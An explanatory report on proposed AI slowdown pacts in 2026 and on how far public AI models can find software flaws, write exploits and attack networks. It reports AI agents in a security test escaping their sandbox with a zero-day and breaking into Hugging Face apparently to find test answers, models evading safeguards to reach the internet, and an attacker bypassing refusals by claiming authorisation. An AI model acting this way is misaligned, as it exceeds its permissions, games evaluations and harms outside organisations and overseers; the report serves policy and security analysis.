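# Voluntary AI slowdown pacts and capabilities the public already has

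## What the AI companies have proposed, and what is already public

A voluntary AI slowdown pact would be an agreement among AI companies to develop their most capable models more slowly than they could, without being legally required to. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed a slower pace, and more than a thousand AI industry employees asked the US government to help build the means to achieve it. These companies develop frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They use the term "pacing" for deliberately controlling how fast more capable models arrive.

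Part of the worry is about computer security. AI models can now find flaws in software and help people use them to break in, and some models that anyone can download or use in a browser have some of this ability. If a company slows its next model, that does not affect copies of earlier models that people have already downloaded. Whether a pact could still help depends on how people attack and fix software, and on how much control a developer keeps over a model after releasing it.

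### From a flaw to a patch

Most mistakes in software threaten nobody. Suppose a web server reserves memory for a user name of 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the name fits. This mistake is a flaw, or bug, and a visitor who types 70 characters may crash the server. A bug is also a vulnerability if an outsider could use it to break the software's security, for instance to read other people's data or run their own commands. Whether this bug is a vulnerability depends on what the server stores in memory right after the 64th character. If it stores the address of its next instruction there, a visitor who overwrites that address can make the server run instructions its programmer never intended.

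An exploit is the code or method that does this on purpose. Writing one usually takes more skill than noticing the flaw, because the overlong name must have exactly the right contents, get past the protections in modern operating systems, and work on machines other than the author's. An intruder often needs more than one exploit. They may use one to get into a machine and a second to gain an administrator's rights on it, called privilege escalation, before moving on to the machine that holds what they want.

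A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, in this case a line that checks the length of the name. The maintainer, the person or company responsible for the software, writes and publishes it. An exploit keeps working on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Once the patch is public, anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one. Specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day if the maintainer does not yet know about it and so has had zero days to fix it.

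Attackers and defenders begin with the same search for bugs. Both read the code, or feed it odd inputs, to find a place where the programmer assumed something that need not be true. Both then build an input that triggers the failure. The defender needs this proof as much as the attacker does, because maintainers receive false alarms and want to see the crash for themselves. The defender then sends the proof to the maintainer, while the attacker keeps it and builds an exploit on top. An AI model that does the search well therefore has a dual-use capability, one useful for both defence and attack, and a bare request to find the bug in a piece of code reveals little about whether an attacker or a defender is asking.

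The work that follows is less equal between attackers and defenders. An attacker may need only one usable vulnerability, whereas a defender has to fix all the ones that matter and get the fixes installed. In the defender's favour, the owner of a program can normally read all of its source code, and a single patch closes the hole for everyone who applies it. Anthropic alone has addressed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

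### What a developer still controls after release

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, which developers call parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, which users can run on their own machines and train further. Further training can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot see what people ask the model to do, cut off their access or recall the copies. Its licence terms offer some protection against misuse by an identifiable company, but very little against an anonymous intruder. It can decide not to publish the next version, but if it publishes one with better safeguards, people who dislike them can keep using the old one. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an article from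 the news site Axios, otherwise discusses the largest companies, but it notes that safety advocates have long worried about such downloadable and customisable systems.

A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or another provider, and users reach it over the internet. The host can keep records of requests, block dangerous ones with a second program called a classifier, and ask users to prove who they are. It can also switch the model off, which nobody can do once the weights are on thousands of private disks. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls before users regained access.

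This control has gaps. Users can lie about their purposes, and an exploit written with a hosted model's help still works after the host closes the user's account. The developer also loses control if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then run the model as freely as if it had been published. Anthropic is using its current delay in training partly to work on protection against theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

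People can thus use open-weight models and generally available hosted models without being vetted. They can also use free security software that needs no AI, such as programs that feed an application random input until it crashes. All of these count as public tools here.

### April to July 2026

In April Anthropic was limiting access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withholding it from the general public. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scornful of the company's talk of slowing, cites an October message by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He says that the company held Mythos back from February to June and that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

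Then the US government began restricting models itself. Nolan describes the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and a similar intervention at OpenAI. Officials judged that GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those that had prompted the limits on Anthropic, and OpenAI had to postpone the wider launch and offer the model in restricted tiers. According to the Agence France-Presse report *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* in The Straits Times, both companies complied voluntarily until the government reversed its orders.

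In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable prototype for internal use. The models used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to get out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they had concluded that the answers to the test might be there. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were extremely focused on solving the test. Hugging Face detected and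 contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack. Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September each acknowledged that one of its models had broken into outside organisations during security testing, according to a chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

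### The letter of 28 July

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading companies published an open letter of a few sentences, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate past anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also write that competition puts pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of development across the whole frontier.

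The letter's only request is for Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

The request is narrower than some of the coverage implied. It is only for building tools, and it concerns the development of AI, whereas The Straits Times said the signatories wanted help slowing the release of the most advanced models. Nolan notes that they are not asking any company to slow down at present. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself. The request also concerns a particular kind of progress, AI systems that do AI research, and does not cover software vulnerabilities.

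They do come up in comments that some signatories added in a personal capacity. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta and a computer-security professor at Berkeley, points to two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. She writes that frontier agents can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software, which could allow large-scale cyberattacks if safeguards are missing. OpenAI's models were taking the ExploitGym test when they broke into Hugging Face.

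On 29 July the website of *Pacing the Frontier* listed 1,171 employees and 76 personal comments, and Nolan put the number of signatories above 1,200 the same day. By 19 September the site listed 1,386 names and 100 comments. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said in an interview released on the day of the letter that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden", and that it would have to do so without the companies appearing to collude.

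The signatories disagree on much. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world must coordinate to slow a deadly race. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. The Decoder reports that he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, believes that pacing can work only internationally and that doing it badly could make matters worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

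So the number of signatures measures support for being able to slow AI development, but is only weak evidence of support for actually slowing it. A signature by an employee, even a chief scientist, doesn't commit any company to anything.

### September to December 2026

The company heads went further on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the day. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace model development. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether the four meant the same thing by "slow".

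Little of that day's agreement committed anyone to act. Amodei later summarised his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, joint work by industry and democratic governments on the pace of AI, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver before the companies coordinated, since competition law limits what rivals may agree. A few days later Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the three developers had already been working together on safety for several weeks, with no mention of a slower pace.

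In the same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September, it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (the older name of Musk's company) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these limits how fast the companies develop AI.

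On 30 November Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. They said the company's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and they announced no new pause.

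Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR made that estimate before Amodei announced the delay, so it cannot show whether the delay works, but it suggests that the company was speeding up through most of the year in which its chief executive was calling for restraint.

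News coverage up to 3 December mentions no signed agreement among the companies to slow development. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". The existing measures are a joint request by employees to one government, a pledge about evaluators that two companies made in parallel, an accord on other matters, and pauses that each company chose and timed for itself. Either company could end its pause at any time without breaking a promise to the other.

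### Three things called slowing

People in this debate use "slowing" for three different acts. The first is slowing training, so that a company keeps developing less capable models for longer before it builds a stronger one. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example, as is its 14-day wait, which users would never notice but which keeps a new model from speeding up work on its successor. The second is finishing a model and holding it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The third is releasing a model but restricting who may use it, as OpenAI did with the tiers of GPT-5.6.

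These acts reach different capabilities. The table sorts them by where a capability sits at the moment when a company decides to slow.

| | In an open-weight model already published | In a hosted model already in general release | In a finished model not yet released | In a model not yet trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing training | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays it |
| Holding finished models back | No effect | No effect | Keeps it from the public | Can keep it from the public later |
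| Restricting who may use a model | No effect | Can withdraw it from some or all users | Can limit it to chosen users | Can limit it later, if the model is hosted |

No agreement among the companies would change anything in the first column. An open-weight model that can find a certain kind of flaw today will still be able to find it after every frontier developer has stopped work, and its users may get more out of it by training it further or writing better software around it. Only the third act affects a hosted model in general release, and the effect may be small if users who lose the model can switch to another tool with roughly the same capability.

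The third column needs a qualification, because a model that the public cannot use can still do damage. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and no customer had asked either model to attack anybody. A stronger test environment might have prevented the break-in, and so might a decision not to train such a model until that environment existed. Slower training could therefore help prevent accidents inside the companies that limits on release would not.

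For misuse by outsiders, the order is nearly the reverse. Delaying the start of a model's training from November to January doesn't take anything from attackers or give defenders anything new until the model would have been released, months later. The hold on general release takes effect sooner. Tech Trenches says it covers some of Anthropic's newer models until the classifiers that catch misuse improve, but notes that Claude Opus 5.5 still came out on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. UA.News, citing the notes to Amodei's essay, reports that smaller-scale research has also continued inside the company, and he expects it to make up part of the lost time.

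## How much vulnerability discovery public tools can already do

How easily attackers could replace a model they lose access to depends on what they use it for. Finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and carrying an attack through a company's network take different skills, and by December 2026 these had spread unevenly. Small open-weight models can find many flaws if someone builds a system to direct them and filter out their mistakes. The ability to write exploits for well-protected software has spread least. People with little skill can carry out whole attacks on poorly defended companies using an ordinary hosted model, and one open-weight model has completed such an attack in a simulation.

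### How far open-weight models trail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison with open-weight models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese models that it thought likely to lead the open-weight field, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and concluded that they performed like hosted frontier models from four to seven months earlier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

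One of AISI's tests had 70 separate problems in areas such as exploiting flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI considers 18 of them solvable by a technical person with little security experience, 25 by someone with one to three years in the field, 19 by someone with three to ten years and 8 by someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per problem and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.) GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

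The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. The model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was never among the best models at hacking.

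The lag is probably longer on the network attack because the steps form a chain. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't retry, it will complete all 32 steps in about half of its runs. At 95%, it will complete them in fewer than a fifth. Real models do retry, but a weakness too small to notice on separate problems can still make most long attacks fail. Some steps are also harder than others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that models did much worse on a simulated company attack when they had to reverse-engineer something or manage several processes at once. AISI can't tell from its runs whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or failed to keep a long plan coherent. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate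 problems.

AISI did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But the simulated networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company.

The bigger limitation is that the lag only describes the past. In February AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two hosted models then went well beyond that trend. They were Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on AISI's hardest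 separate problems, 71.4% against 68.6%, as Digital Today reported. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February, before this jump, and AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it.

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model, and it later published the weights. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable hosted models did so six and seven times. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by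 itself, once someone has told it to and given it initial access. An open-weight model therefore completed this attack about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but far less reliably than the best hosted models in July.

Later measurements don't show the lag shrinking further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored at the level hosted models had reached six to seven months earlier. The index and AISI's tests measure different things, so the results are compatible with a lag that has barely changed since July.

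A November test by the evaluation company Vals made the gap look smaller. Vals built two simulated company networks and compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model that only approved partners can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a WIRED article, reports that DeepSeek's model met 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's met 81%. In the harder scenario, which required breaking into one company to reach another, DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. DeepSeek's model could easily still be half a year behind despite the small difference in scores, because objectives that are easy for both models bring their scores closer together.

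Frontier models have also moved on to harder targets. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network that was much better protected and had no deliberately planted way through. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI has so far reported results on this network only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how an open-weight model would do.

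### Finding flaws

Fuzzers, programs that feed software random input, were finding flaws long before language models existed. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and randomly change it again, so they gradually get deeper into the program. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs fuzzers on open-source software, had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

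Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors because these tend to crash the program. They often miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a bug that shows a website's customers each other's records. They also work poorly when an input has to meet several exact conditions at once. Somebody usually has to write a small program that connects the fuzzer to the code being tested.

Language models can do some of what fuzzers can't. The US defence research agency DARPA tested the two together in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Four teams released their systems as open source on the day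 of the results, and the other three were to follow. The systems depended on hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but anyone who downloads a system can adapt it to an open-weight model.

The sharpest dispute about public tools concerns two flaws that Mythos Preview found in free operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. The FreeBSD flaw resembles the overlong user name described earlier. The program reserves 128 bytes of memory and copies in a credential of up to 400 bytes without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and depends on how the program compares numbers that wrap around when they get too large.

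*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests that Fort, chief scientist at AISLE, ran within days of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE sells AI tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Fort gave the vulnerable code to a range of small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models he tried detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, one model identified the full problem, another identified most of it, and a third described the code as robust.

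A reader then pointed out that one of these models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when he gave it the patched code. Fort reran six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw every time in the old code, but only one consistently recognised that the patch had fixed it. A model that also flags safe code would send maintainers many false reports, so the perfect score on the vulnerable code is weaker evidence of the models' ability than it seems.

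The more basic objection is that Fort had already done most of the search by choosing which code to show the models. His prompt for the OpenBSD flaw even asked them to consider numbers that wrap around. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, with eight attempts each. None gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. They did much better when shown only the relevant function. The three US models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts and Alibaba's Qwen did in seven, though they often missed part of the explanation. Even the whole-file test gave the models a head start, because somebody had to pick that file out of thousands.

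Fort tried to avoid the search problem by having a cheap model read everything. For *System Over Model*, he wrote a free program that scans a codebase one file at a time. For each file, a model writes a short briefing, a second request looks for flaws, and further requests try to refute any flaws reported. He ran it on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines of code, using OpenAI's smallest hosted model. The scan took ten hours, and all his experiments that weekend cost less than $100.

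Hundreds of reported flaws passed the automatic checks. Fort and his coding assistants reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked and found that some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the security team began investigating a memory error that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. When Fort tested open-weight models on the file containing that error, each found it in at least two of three tries.

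This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws in important software without anyone telling them where to look. It is weaker evidence that they can replace Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that Fort never claimed to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way, and Fort says that all the models missed some flaws his company had found earlier. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently tried to repeat the FreeBSD result by running Fort's program on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both models appeared to miss the flaw at first, but a second run put that result in doubt.

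The larger hosted models come closer. In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, the security company Vidoc reports that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced Mythos's findings in FreeBSD and in Botan, a cryptography library, for less than $30 per file. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw. Both models only partly reproduced two others, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

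A restricted model may not be the best tool for finding some kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* looked at flaws that let website users see other people's data by changing a number in a request. An open-weight model found more of these flaws than Mythos, with fewer false alarms, for $4.29 a run. Semgrep cautions that it graded Mythos by a different method and that Mythos was looking for many kinds of flaw at once. Still, these flaws are common and easy to abuse, and an attacker could find them even with a model that is only second-best at finding exotic memory errors.

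Mythos seems better at searching large and complicated programs. According to the penetration tester's essay, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, 271 of which Mythos had found. On curl, a much smaller program that many people and AI tools had already examined, it found only one minor flaw. So the restricted model's advantage probably grows with the size of the program and the subtlety of the flaw. Anyone willing to set up a pipeline and check the results can already do much of the easier searching.

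### Writing exploits

ExploitBench, a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models write exploits, separately from how well they find flaws. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw, only turn it into the most powerful exploit it can. Triggering a crash earns a few points, and arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like, earns the most.

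The table combines the results for Kimi K3 with those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from earlier in July.

| Model | Who can use it | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone (open-weight) | 21% and 24% in two tests |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone (open-weight) | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | General public, with safeguards | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | General public, with safeguards | 41% |
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57% |
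| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 test, average | Hosted | 76% |

Kimi K3 scored surprisingly close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even though CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off and the public has to use them with the safeguards on. The open-weight models were much less restrictive. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks. An open-weight model with a lower score may therefore be more useful to some attackers than a hosted model that refuses.

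The gap between the models is wider at the top of the scale than in their scores. UK AISI and CAISI found that the leading US models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3 could make V8 malfunction, sometimes in ways an expert could build on, but it could not take full control. Chrome is among the best-protected programs in common use, so Kimi K3 might still succeed against an old router or a neglected company server.

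Fort's experiments point to a similar limit. He told his models that the FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send only about 300 bytes at a time, while the full exploit needed more than 1,000. Mythos had solved this by delivering its exploit in 15 parts, which none of the small models suggested. Several proposed other approaches that looked plausible, but Fort didn't build or run them to see whether they would work. Semgrep's *Mythos* likewise argues that Mythos made its biggest advance in writing exploits rather than finding flaws.

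The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own hardware. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model adapted public exploits to new circumstances and was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025. It also made progress on tasks that involved researching vulnerabilities in real software and proving that they mattered, but it completed none of them. Those tasks required the model to do the whole job, whereas Fort's small models found real flaws in FreeBSD but needed people to check them and didn't have to produce a finished exploit.

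### Running a whole operation

An attacker often doesn't need a new flaw or exploit, because many companies run software with known holes, leave services open to the internet or lose their passwords. In June 2026 the research group OALABS described one person who used generally available models to take advantage of this. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he had installed AI agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied his files and gave them to OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions.

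The sessions show that the attacker broke into at least 14 companies. He gave vague instructions, and the agent looked for exposed services, identified weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected data. He was careless enough to ask it for help with his CV, which contained his full name. Claude flagged only nine policy violations and OpenAI's Codex only one, and he usually got past them by claiming the work was authorised. OALABS found no evidence that he made any money. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025.

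The case shows that a person with little skill can break into real companies with models that were generally available at the time. That matters more here than another benchmark score because real companies' systems, unlike The Last Ones, aren't designed to contain an attack path. But we can't estimate from one careless attacker how often such break-ins happen, and more careful attackers are less likely to leave their records where researchers can read them.

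Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds evidence about more experienced attackers. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including suspected Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations and data theft by suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one of the thefts, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. The attackers in the hacking cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no such misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusual, can only report what it noticed, and has an interest in showing that its strongest safeguards work. Still, the cases support its argument that AI has so far helped criminals mainly by speeding up every stage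 of an attack, rather than by supplying new exploits.

These attackers relied on hosted models. Cisco's Talos security group studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online and found that they also mostly used closed models, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August. Uren believes that the OALABS attacker could now carry out the same attacks with the open-weight model Qwen 3.6. That is plausible for simple break-ins, but nobody has documented a comparable series of attacks using an open-weight model. Attackers may prefer hosted models because they are better, or just because they are convenient and the safeguards on older ones are easy to get around. If convenience is the reason, stricter safeguards would push attackers towards open-weight models without stopping many of them.

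### What it costs

Money is not much of an obstacle to any of this. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On separate problems that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per problem and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. In the November Vals test, DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 per attempt and OpenAI's cost $17 to $46.

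Low prices partly make up for low reliability, because an attacker whose model succeeds once in ten runs can run it ten times or try it on ten companies. But in a real network the nine failures could alert a defender, and AISI's simulation does not penalize alerts.

These are prices for using a model on somebody else's computers. Running a large open-weight model privately, where no provider can watch, costs far more to set up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding them takes about ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, and running the model requires further memory. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, ten cost nearly $1,000 a day. A criminal gang or a government can afford that, but the OALABS attacker, who was working from stolen AI accounts on a hijacked server, might not have been able to.

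The smaller GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs only about 10 gigabytes at the same compression, which fits on a good gaming computer. When given the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, it found the flaw in two of three tries.

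## The case for slowing the frontier even after capabilities have spread

Slowing the frontier would not take away any of these tools, and advocates of a slowdown rarely claim that it would. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) even reassures readers that if the companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, everyone could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as before. The advocates are worried about models that nobody has built yet.

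### Amodei's essay

The fullest argument by a company head is Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He fears that this process, which he calls recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he thinks more capable agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period ends between March and September 2027, so nobody can check the forecast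 yet.

Amodei saw little use for a slowdown in 2023. Neither he nor Altman signed that year's open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He objected by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way. He compares studying their alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he now believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to advance alignment.

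A year or two is far more than anyone has delivered. Anthropic's delay of six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

Of his three steps, only bringing in outside evaluators did not depend on anybody else. The evaluators would have desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not cut a finding because it was unfavourable. Infobae points out that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does, which is different from slowing down.

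The other two steps would limit speed. Companies in democratic countries would agree on some limits, and governments would negotiate the rest with China. Amodei would begin with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he does not want US companies to slow down while Chinese ones advance freely. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, and hopes a longer US lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate.

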